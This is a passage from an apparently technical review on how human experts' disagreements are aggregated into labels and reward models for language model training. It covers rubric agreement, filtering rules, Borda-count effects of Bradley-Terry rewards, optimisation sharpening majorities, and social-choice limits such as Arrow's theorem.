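Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, found similar difficulty in Japan. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria to Japanese medicine, then had pairs of physicians check whether an answer met each criterion. The pairs agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements, with a kappa of 0.51. The physicians were also reviewing the criteria in the same session, so some may have judged answers against criteria they wanted to rewrite. Agreement might have been higher with a finished rubric.

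### Agreement on factual checks

Experts can agree almost completely when the criteria are factual enough. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test in which language models produce professional documents from collections of plans, charts, maps and other files. Its 200 tasks have an average of about 71 criteria each. One task asks for a report ranking the five best council buildings in an English city for solar panels, so a criterion can state which buildings belong in the table.

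For 50 of the tasks, three experts independently checked a document against the more important criteria without knowing which model had produced it. Any two of them agreed on 99.8% of judgements, compared with about 58% expected by chance. Singh and colleagues say this was to be expected, because the criteria check objective matters such as calculated values, required fields and explicit formatting rules.

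Professionals in GDPval agreed much less often, 71% of the time by the same formula, but they were choosing the better of two pieces of work, which meant weighing accuracy, presentation and usefulness together. The tasks and experts also differed, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap. An agreement rate of 99.8% also allows for very few ordinary mistakes, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the exercise.

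The experts in the test came from nine fields, including law, finance, science and software. Singh and colleagues report only a combined figure for agreement, so it is unclear whether lawyers agree as often as engineers. The kind of question may matter more than the profession. Two lawyers should be able to check whether a memo gives the correct expiry date of a lease, but they may well differ over whether its advice to renegotiate is wise. Similarly, two programmers can agree that some code passes its tests but disagree about whether a colleague could maintain it.

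### Disagreement about the criteria

Precise criteria make grading more consistent, but somebody still has to choose them. For example, Hisada and colleagues translated a HealthBench conversation about chest pain and its rubric into Japanese without adapting them. The conversation came from Brazil, and the rubric awarded nine points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. An AI grader judged that none of 54 language model answers to the translated conversation met this criterion. When the researchers changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the same answers met it.

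Human graders would probably have agreed almost perfectly on the unadapted criterion, since anyone can see whether an answer contains a particular telephone number. Their grades would have been accurate, but the test would still have penalised good advice for a patient in Japan.

HealthBench's original rubrics also contain disagreements between their writers. Hisada and colleagues found a rubric that gave seven points for telling the user to stop a medication and took away ten for the same advice. They suggest that several physicians wrote criteria and nobody reconciled them. Two graders could agree 100% of the time that an answer met both criteria, even though the rubric's writers apparently disagreed about whether the user should stop the medication.

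The same could happen to psychiatrists A and C. Suppose a new rubric has one criterion for telling the user that they are talking to an AI and another for recommending professional help. Both psychiatrists would tick the same boxes for nearly every answer. But A might give more points to the referral and C to the disclaimer, so their versions of the rubric could rank the same answers differently, as the two doctors' rubrics did for the ibuprofen question. A published agreement rate for either version would be high but would not reveal this disagreement.

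Researchers seldom measure how much experts disagree about grading criteria. In the Japanese project, pairs of physicians gave the same verdict on 93.7% of the criteria they reviewed. But they approved nearly all the criteria, so chance-corrected agreement was close to zero, and a specialist had already reviewed the criteria. Accepting a reasonable criterion is also easier than thinking of a missing one. A harder test would be to have several physicians write rubrics for the same conversation without seeing each other's drafts, then compare how the same answers rank under each rubric.

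## What happens to a disagreement before training?

Most training methods need one label or score for each item, even when experts disagree about it. Whoever builds the dataset therefore needs a rule for combining conflicting judgements, and usually applies it to thousands of items without looking at each one.

Suppose that, for the earlier question about ibuprofen and a blood-pressure tablet, 70% of qualified doctors would prefer answer A, which explains the risks, and 30% would prefer answer B, which tells the user to ask a pharmacist. The people who build the dataset see only the choices of the few doctors they ask, so they don't know these percentages. The label also depends partly on their rule for combining those choices.

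| Rule | Items kept | Kept items with label A | Score gap learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Two doctors, coin toss if they split | 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 78% | 1.29 |
| Two doctors, a third settles splits | 100% | 78% | 1.29 |
| Majority of five | 100% | 84% | 1.64 |
| Two doctors, splits discarded | 58% | 84% | 1.69 |
| Three doctors, only unanimous items kept | 37% | 93% | 2.54 |

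For example, if two doctors each independently choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, they both choose A 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both choose B 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the company discards the items they disagree on, 58% of such items remain, and 84% of those (49/58) are labeled A.

The last column uses the Bradley-Terry formula to show the gap between the scores a reward model would learn for A and B from thousands of similar items. Discarding items on which two doctors disagree doubles the gap, and keeping only items on which three doctors agree triples it. In either case, the reward model would favour A much more strongly than the doctors do as a group.

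### One rater per item

With one rater per question, the dataset stores a single choice and no sign that anyone would have disagreed. Using one rater is cheap, and reasonable when a company would rather cover many questions once than a few questions repeatedly. Across many similar questions, the choices also preserve the 70/30 split. But nobody can measure agreement from this data or find out which questions divide doctors.

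NVIDIA, for example, moved away from this approach over the course of its HelpSteer series. For the first set, *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters in the United States scored answers for helpfulness and four other qualities, with one rater per answer. At least two people then reviewed each rating. These reviews could catch careless work, but checking an existing score is not the same as rating the answer independently.

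A single choice may not be the rater's settled view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

### Majority vote

A majority vote usually records only the winning answer, so a 2–1 vote looks the same as a 3–0 vote. This suits factual questions that most raters get right. If 70% of doctors prefer answer A, 30% prefer B, and A is correct, asking three doctors instead of one reduces the error rate from 30% to 22%. But if the doctors disagree because they have different standards, 22% of such items are labeled B only because at least two of the three doctors happened to come from the minority.

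Combining several raters' choices can increase agreement only a little. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites an OpenAI project on summaries in which agreement between raters was 72%. Taking the most common choice of three raters increased it to 77% but required three times as many judgements.

With an even number of raters, there may be no majority. MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so a "majority expert label" depends on a tie-breaking rule for about half the dataset. If a coin toss breaks ties, the ibuprofen item gets the label A 70% of the time, the same as with one doctor. The second doctor's judgement is useful only if the dataset records that the two disagreed.

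*Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the separate problem that several answers may be acceptable. All the doctors might accept either answer about ibuprofen, even though 70% slightly prefer A. If the dataset stores only the winner, the model can't learn that B was also acceptable.

### Averages

An average can preserve how strongly raters prefer one answer over another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's dataset of 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie.

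Suppose seven of ten doctors call A "better" and three call B "better", where "better" means a difference of two points. The average is 0.8 points in favour of A, which rounds to "slightly better", although no doctor thought the difference was slight. The psychiatrists' averaged ratings had the same problem. Averaging is more reasonable when raters share a standard and differ by small, random amounts.

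For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues combined averaging with several filters:

- If even one rater said that neither answer was valid, they removed the item.
- They kept the three judgements that agreed most with each other and dropped the rest.
- If those three were still more than two points apart, they removed the item.
- They averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number. If the result was zero, they published the item but didn't use it to train their reward models.

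The first filter gives a small minority a veto. If 10% of doctors would call both answers invalid, a panel of five has a 41% chance of including at least one of them.

The other filters' effect on the ibuprofen item depends on how strong the doctors' preferences are. If the preferences are slight, a 2–1 split among three doctors averages a third of a point and rounds to zero, so only unanimous items, 37% of the total, reach the reward model. If the preferences are firm, at two points each way, and five doctors judge the item, at least three must be on the same side. The rule then keeps three identical judgements and drops the rest. The label is the same as in a majority vote of five, but it looks unanimous.

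HelpSteer3 reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, a measure of agreement that gives larger disagreements more weight. It attributes this to strict recruitment and quality control, but also to the removal of outlying judgements and disputed items. The figure therefore describes the judgements that were kept and doesn't show that specialists agree this closely before filtering.

Averaging scores can also produce doubtful preference pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a separate reward model to check pairs built from HelpSteer's mean scores, and the model often scored the rejected answer higher. This suggests that small differences between averages are a weak basis for choosing the preferred answer, though it doesn't prove the labels wrong, because the reward model's scores reflect the preferences it was trained on.

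### Discarding items on which raters split

Discarding the items that experts disagree on keeps disputed labels out of the training data. This makes sense if most disagreements come from broken prompts or careless work, and if the company has enough data without those items.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach in unusual detail. At least three raters scored each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart on a five-point scale. Answers had an average of 3.41 raters, so about a fifth needed the extra two if all the others had exactly three.

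The researchers kept the three closest scores, and their supplier removed the work of raters who often disagreed with others or whom it considered untrustworthy. The researchers then discarded about 10% of the items, whose remaining scores were still too far apart. The final dataset of 10,681 prompts leaves out about half of all the ratings.

Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after these improvements, and to 0.791 after the final filter. Some of the rise probably came from clearer guidelines, because the researchers also explained how to handle difficult cases, such as prompts with unclear instructions. The published figures don't separate the effect of the clearer guidelines from the effect of dropping the judgements that disagreed.

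*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later released the individual ratings for both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, including those for items that HelpSteer2 had discarded. Raters preferred different answers in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. Agreement between raters, based on the scores they gave the two answers in each HelpSteer2 pair, had a weighted kappa of only 0.389.

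A filter like this removes hard cases more often than easy ones. Suppose doctors split 95/5 on 1,000 of a company's items, 70/30 on another 1,000 and 50/50 on a third 1,000. The company asks two doctors about each item and discards the item if they disagree. On average, it keeps 905 items from the first group, 580 from the second and 500 from the third. The easiest items grow from a third of the dataset to 46%. The 500 items kept from the third group now look unanimous, even though doctors are evenly divided on them.

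The items a company discards because of disagreement may not be inherently ambiguous. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers, with two students per pair. The students scored each answer on its own and, at another time, chose between the two. Discarding the 10% to 13% of cases with the largest disagreements raised agreement (weighted kappa) from 0.48 to 0.70 for the scores and from 0.43 to 0.72 for the choices. But the disputed items in the two tasks overlapped by only about 25%, so a company using the other format would have discarded mostly different items.

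### Adjudication and discussion

In adjudication, one person, usually a senior reviewer, decides what to do when raters disagree. The dataset stores that decision, often without the original judgements. Adjudication suits questions that a more careful or knowledgeable person can settle, such as whether an answer gives the right dose.

Two doctors split on 42% of items like the ibuprofen example. If a different randomly chosen doctor settles each split, the result is the same as a majority vote of three. But a company may send every split to the same reviewer, whose standard then determines the label for all of that 42%. Overall, 91% of these items get the label A if that reviewer always prefers A, and 49% do if the reviewer always prefers B.

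Adjudication can also reveal a bad question. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes a way to test AI systems in businesses. At least two people grade each task, and a third settles disagreements. If agreement between graders, measured by kappa, is below 0.6, the company revises the rubric and has people grade the work again. This would help if the graders had misunderstood a criterion, but less if they understood it and disagreed about what good work requires.

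Discussion can correct mistakes more directly. In the OpenAI project on summaries, researchers who worked alone agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Gooding and Mansoor report that agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed the comparisons. The psychiatrist who overlooked the words "four days" would probably change their mind when a colleague pointed them out. But a junior doctor may also give way to a senior one without being persuaded. If a panel always follows its most senior member, the ibuprofen item gets the label A 70% of the time, the same as if that doctor had worked alone. The final label doesn't show whether doctors were persuaded or just gave way, so it is worth saving their judgements from before the discussion.

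Some test-makers have experts discuss their rankings. *EditScore* (2025) assigned two experts to discuss each item in an image-editing test and used the rankings they agreed on to produce 3,072 preference pairs. This was test data about images, but the same method could be used for written answers.

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) combined discussion with adjudication to study how researchers report human judgements. Two people recorded details of each project, discussed their differences and called in a third person if they couldn't agree. Before discussion, they agreed on 79.2% of entries. The method suits this kind of question because a paper usually either states what its raters were paid or doesn't. The work was slow, however, and cost an estimated €6,300 for 72 projects. The team also excluded some papers because even a third opinion didn't settle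 how many projects each one contained.

They then had a language model extract the same details from 1,603 papers covering 2,667 projects. The model found a description of the raters' expertise for 86.5% of projects, but many had no agreement figures or no explanation of how the researchers settled disagreements. Papers that used people to judge models' answers included fewer of these details than papers that built datasets.

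### Keeping only the criteria that most experts endorse

A company that trains on rubrics can apply similar rules to the criteria. Suppose 70% of doctors prefer A because it names the people at higher risk, and 30% prefer B because it sends the user to a pharmacist without adding detail that might be misread. If the company keeps only criteria that more than half of doctors endorse, it drops the one favoring B, and A always scores higher even though 30% of doctors would have chosen B. If the company requires 75% support, it drops both criteria and the rubric can't separate the answers.

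The core version of the CoVal dataset, described earlier, follows a similar rule. This kind of rule is reasonable for minimum standards, such as telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. It is less suitable for style or approach, where a minority's criterion may describe another good answer.

### The case for cleaning

If raters click at random or misread the question, some of a reward model's training is wasted on fitting their mistakes. Conflicting labels can also cause it to learn the wrong patterns. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text formatting.

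More careful data also seemed to produce a better reward model in NVIDIA's tests. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rate the better answer higher. The same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the first HelpSteer, which had more answers but only one rater for each. But HelpSteer2 also used different prompts and included answers from stronger models, so the extra raters and filtering may explain only part of the improvement.

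*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 automated cleaning methods on four preference datasets. The most reliable method removed a recorded preference if at least four of six public reward models scored the other answer higher. Yeh and Li then trained a language model on the remaining data and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The average score rose on all four datasets, with the largest gain on a safety dataset, from 6.32 to 8.48. Reversing the disputed preferences instead of removing them lowered the score on that dataset to 3.18. When Yeh and Li examined 50 of the items removed from HelpSteer2, they found that many had vague or empty prompts, so neither answer was worth learning from.

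Other methods did harm. On HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA had already filtered heavily, eight of the 13 produced a lower score than no further cleaning.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that they couldn't count how many good labels each method removed, because they had no record of which labels were right. They also used reward models both to help choose the data and to score the result. If those models favor the majority's preferences, removing a careful minority's preferences could also raise the score.

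### The case against

Raters who disagree with the majority may be careless, or they may be applying a different standard. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 disputed pairs of answers from each of their two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, while differences in length contributed to 38% and 44%. Unclear prompts were another common cause. The researchers sometimes disagreed with each other about the causes, but most of these disputes are hard to dismiss as mistakes.

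Agreement with the majority is a poor test of whether a rater is careful. A careless rater who always picks the longer answer could match the majority more often than a careful doctor who holds a minority view. Agreement with gold labels is a similarly poor test of expertise.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports a similar problem with methods for detecting spam, meaning responses that people submit without attempting the task. Many methods were about equally accurate at identifying spammers, but some were far more likely to remove honest raters who disagreed. On subjective questions, spammers' answers were often less random than other people's because some spammers repeated a fixed pattern, so a filter that looks for unusual answers can miss them.

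Asking the same people again would help distinguish the two explanations. If 70% of doctors always choose A and 30% always choose B, every doctor would repeat their choice. If each doctor instead wavers, choosing A 70% of the time, only 58% would. Filtering by attention checks is also safer than filtering by agreement, because a failed check is evidence of carelessness. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 judgements because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

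*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method for estimating a separate correct label for each group of raters, along with each rater's competence. In simulations, the competence estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with raters' true competence and worked about equally well for majority and minority groups. But some items had too few minority raters to distinguish a real difference from spam. The same problem would often arise with only two or three experts per item.

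### Experiments that compare the two

Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons of summaries: one with the highest agreement between raters, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range of agreement, and one random sample. The balanced set produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the worst. The difference wasn't due to the quantity of data, since the sets were the same size.

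The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of other summaries. For how well a summary selected the important points, the correlation was 0.74 for the balanced set and 0.51 for the high-agreement set. For how well it matched the facts in its source, the correlation was 0.35 for the balanced set and 0.75 for the high-agreement set. The model trained on the high-agreement set seems to have learned to recognise factual errors but learned less about what makes a summary useful. A company that discards every example on which raters disagree might see the same pattern.

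Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the rules more directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 answers, mostly about gender, for toxicity and other qualities. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time. The researchers trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings under each of five rules and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became.

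| Rule | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use the first rater only | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked best, but it also left the most data. Requiring unanimity would have left only about one answer in seven, which could explain much of its poor result. Averaging the ratings did much better than using only the first rater's, and that comparison is fairer because both methods should give one label per answer. But this experiment used ordinary people's ratings, and an AI grader measured toxicity. It doesn't show that averaging would work as well for doctors who disagree about treatment.

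A reward model trained on every individual judgement may still not learn where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on either the combined labels or all the individual ones. On MultiPref, the models predicted raters' choices about equally well, at 66.3% with combined labels and 64.8% with individual ones. When raters agreed on a pair, the model trained on individual labels was less confident, giving the chosen answer a 67% chance of being preferred, compared with 79% for the other model. But under both methods, the gap between the two answers' scores was slightly worse than chance at identifying the pairs on which raters strongly disagreed.

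## Whose judgement weighs most when all are pooled into one reward?

Even when a company keeps every individual judgement, raters don't all have equal influence. The reward model usually learns from one large pool of comparisons with no record of who made them, so a rater who labels ten times as many items as a colleague has ten times the influence.

Suppose nine doctors each judge 100 pairs of answers and a tenth judges 1,000. The tenth supplies 1,000 of the 1,900 judgements, or 53%. If that doctor prefers cautious answers and the other nine prefer direct ones, the reward model will on balance score cautious answers higher, although nobody at the company decided to give that doctor more weight than the other nine combined.

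*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained on pooled comparisons serves each person as well, on average, as a lottery would. For each question, the lottery picks one rater at random, with probability equal to their share of the labels on that question, and gives the answer that rater would choose. The proof assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the answers, that users ask the same mix of questions as the raters saw, and that the model picks between two answers with exactly the probabilities the reward model predicts.

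A person's share of the labels can differ by subject. A doctor who supplies 5% of all the labels but 60% of those about pregnancy has a 60% chance of deciding each answer about pregnancy. Someone who spends two minutes on each comparison also contributes five times as many per hour as someone who spends ten, so deadlines and pay per item affect what the model learns. The format also matters, because ranking many answers yields far more pairs to train on than ranking a few.

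A company can keep the raters who judge the most pairs from having the most influence by giving each rater the same total weight, but then someone who judged five pairs carelessly counts as much as someone who judged 1,000 with care. Capping the number of items per rater is simpler and probably safer. Neither remedy makes the raters representative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward fitted to the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors reflects an implicit rule for combining their views, not society's preferences.

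### Weighting raters by how often they agree

Some methods deliberately give more weight to raters who seem more reliable. The classic one comes from the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979. It needs several raters per item but no list of correct answers:

1. Take the majority's label on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional answers, and estimate how often that rater makes each kind of error.
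3. Recalculate how likely each possible answer is for each item, giving more weight to raters with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The simplest way to weight raters by accuracy, for yes/no labels, is to give a rater with estimated accuracy $p$ a vote worth $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The vote is worth 2.20 at 90% accuracy, 0.41 at 60%, and zero at 50%, so one rater at 90% can outvote five at 60%.

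Pooling judgements works well when raters make unrelated mistakes about the same fact. But suppose five doctors judge whether 100 answers give a safe dose. They all judge 80 correctly. The other 20 concern a drug whose maximum dose was recently lowered. Three doctors remember the old limit and accept those answers, while two know the new limit and reject them.

The algorithm starts from the majority's labels, so it estimates that the three doctors are always right and the other two are right 80% of the time. In fact, the two are always right and the three are right 80% of the time. Even if the company caps estimated accuracy at 99%, the algorithm turns each 3–2 vote into odds of about 60,000 to 1 that the dose is safe. It treats the three doctors' errors as independent, although they all come from one outdated limit. Agreement alone can't reveal this problem, but checking a few items against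 a current reference would.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies a related method to preference pairs. It also estimates reliability from patterns of agreement, and assumes that most raters share the correct view of what is wanted. The method did better than a majority vote in most experiments, especially when raters' error rates differed widely. However, the raters were simulated, the task was to train virtual robots to walk or run, and the researchers judged labels correct by the standard that most raters shared. The method can also help to identify a minority that consistently disagrees, which the researchers call a "cartel". This at least lets a company ask the group's members for their reasons.

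Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) observe in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* that methods like these usually assume each item has one true label with noise around it. For matters of opinion, they instead try to predict the whole spread of views. They had 39 Thai crowdworkers answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then used the answers of about half to predict those of the rest. With answers reduced to two options, a trained model was hardly better than a simple average. With five options, it matched the average using about 44% fewer people. Developers who record only "chosen" and "rejected" may therefore gain little from more sophisticated weighting.

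### The voting rule inside a pooled reward

Even if all raters label the same number of items with equal care, the reward model has to combine their conflicting preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to each rival, added up across all rivals.

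Suppose the model writes three answers to the ibuprofen question. Answer A explains the risks, B sends the user to a pharmacist, and C refuses to discuss medicines. This time, 60% of doctors rank them A, B, C. The other 40% think a detailed explanation is dangerous and rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
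| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but B has the highest total and so gets the highest reward. If the company removes C, the totals are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so A gets the higher reward.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the general result. At the best fit, each answer's predicted total equals its actual total. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores must follow the Borda order. In the example, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A, so the reward model predicts that 58% of doctors prefer B to A, when only 40% do. The error arises because the model gives each answer a single score, and B's score must also reflect that every doctor prefers B to C.

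B is a defensible choice because no doctor ranks it last, whereas 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours widely accepted answers over divisive ones, and that critics think this rewards blandness. C's influence is harder to defend, since no doctor ranks it first.

The 2023 proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give every answer any score. Halpern and colleagues relax the assumption of uniform sampling, so some answers can appear more often than others. In the example, if A and B are equally common, B gets the higher reward when refusals make up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and A does when they make up less. So which answer gets the higher reward could depend on how often the model refused while the company was collecting its data.

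Paraphrases have a similar effect. If the company adds three near-copies of B to the original three answers, and doctors split evenly between the copies, A's total rises to 3.0 and B's to only 2.9. A now wins, although no doctor has changed their mind. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this could well happen. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but someone then has to decide which answers count as similar.

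How the company combines labels also matters. If it takes a majority vote on each pair before it fits the reward, the model ranks answers by how many of these votes they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A gets the highest reward.

Real training differs from the theorem. Many datasets have only one pair of answers per prompt. The Borda winner is then the answer that more raters prefer, and a third answer can affect the result only through what the reward model generalises from other prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed the Borda pattern in a small artificial experiment, where they could calculate the correct totals. For a language model's open-ended answers, it is better to treat Borda count as a tendency than as an exact description.

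Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose some of the doctors who prefer A falsely say they like C, the refusal, better than B. If more than a third of A's supporters do this, B's total falls below 1.2 and A wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues find no such incentive under their own assumptions when raters choose consistently, but their model only chooses between two answers, in proportion to the votes. The incentive in the example arises because training searches for the single answer with the highest score. Raters could do this without knowing the theory, since someone who strongly favours one answer may naturally exaggerate the faults of its main rival.

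### How optimisation enlarges a majority

The reward model scores answers, and the last stage of training determines how strongly those scores affect what the language model writes. If a modest majority of raters prefer one kind of answer, this stage can make the model give that kind almost every time.

Take the simpler case in which 70% of doctors prefer A and 30% prefer B, with no third answer. The best-fitting gap between their scores is $\ln(7/3)$. Developers then apply the penalty for departing from the original model. If $b$ is its weight, written $\beta$ earlier, the best possible result is

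$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is again the original model and $r$ is the score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this as an exponential tilt towards answers with higher rewards. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the new odds of A over B are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = e^{\ln(7/3)/b} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/b}$$

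| Penalty weight $b$ | Odds of A over B | Share of replies that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 69 to 1 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

At a penalty weight of 1, the model reproduces the doctors' 70/30 split, as the lottery would. At a weight of 0.1, it gives the answer that 30% of doctors prefer about once in 4,800 replies. Even a 51/49 split among doctors becomes 60/40 in the model's replies at 0.1 and 98/2 at 0.01.

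How often the original model gave each answer matters most when the penalty is strong. Suppose it gave B nine times as often as A. With $b$ at 1, the trained model would still give B more often, by 27 to 7, but with $b$ at 0.1 it would give A more often, by about 530 to 1.

Earlier choices have the same kind of effect. Discarding the pairs on which two doctors disagree, for example, doubles the gap between the scores, which changes the odds exactly as much as halving $b$. Doubling all the scores has the same effect, so outsiders can't work out from a published penalty weight how far a company has enlarged a majority unless they also know the scale of the rewards.

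These figures are for a model with two possible answers, trained to the best possible solution. In practice, training stops short of that solution, and a real model has a vast number of possible answers. The exact odds will therefore differ, but a weaker penalty should still let the same difference in scores move the model further.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. Lambert includes its most famous result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950, among the limits of trying to turn many people's preferences into one collective preference. Arrow considered rules that take any set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce one group ranking. He proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

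- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always determines the group's.

Borda count breaks the second condition, since removing the refusal changed the order of the other two answers. Deciding every pair by majority vote can instead produce a cycle in the group's preferences, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent this, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

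The theorem covers only rules that use nothing but rankings, and a company may be able to learn how strongly people feel as well. It also doesn't establish how often the conditions conflict in real data. So it doesn't show that training on human judgements is hopeless, but it does mean that a company that relies on rankings can't defend its choice of rule as neutral.

A practical reward model can break even the first condition. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof that a reward model fitted to pooled choices can score the answer every rater prefers below its rival. This can happen because one set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons, and fitting the others well may mean getting the unanimous one wrong. The proof uses a simple reward model that adds up fixed features of each answer, although later work extends the result to richer models. The proof does not show that such failures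 are common.

### How far pooled rewards fall short of average welfare

One way to judge a compromise is by how well off it leaves people on average. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies this measure with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities, the numbers that represent how much each person values an outcome.

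This standard isn't neutral either. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

Comparisons often don't reveal which answer has the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, matters greatly to a minority, while most students would slightly prefer to read something else. Suppose the information is worth 1 to 19% of students and nothing to the rest, and the alternative is worth 0.1 to the other 81% and nothing to the minority. The information then has an average value of 0.19 and the alternative 0.08, but 81% of students would choose the alternative.

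If students always chose the answer they preferred, the grant information would lose by 81 to 19. But students with weak preferences tend to waver. If a student would pick an answer worth 1 over a worthless one 99% of the time, the same formula implies that a student with a preference of 0.1 picks their favourite only 61% of the time. The pooled result is then almost exactly 50/50. It partly reflects how much students care, but not enough to show that the grant information is better.

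Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this can get. They define an alignment method's distortion as the highest average utility that any model could achieve divided by what the method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with a number $s$ for how reliably people pick the better answer. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

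$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

even with unlimited data. If people pick the best possible answer over the worst 99% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34. In the worst case, then, users get around 43% of the average benefit they could have had.

Ordinary pooled rewards have a weaker guarantee. If training doesn't penalize moving away from the original model, and both answers in each pair are drawn independently, their worst case for the same users is between 2.34 and about 5.5. If training limits how far the model can move, the worst case can grow exponentially with $s$, and for some ways of choosing pairs it has no upper limit.

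The exponential result comes from a mismatch like the one in the ibuprofen example. The company mostly compares A and B with a popular answer, C, so their scores reflect how each does against C. But the original model hardly ever writes C, so training can do little except choose between A and B, which raters have seldom compared directly. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the result would be much better if the compared answers came from the original model, as they often do. Their exponential figure therefore shows the risk of badly matched data, but it doesn't estimate the harm done by existing products.

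They also show that an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, 2.34 in this example. It drops the single score and looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote. But *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey and Tamez, 2026) points out that this guarantee covers the population as a whole and doesn't extend to subgroups, so a model could meet it and still serve low-income students badly.

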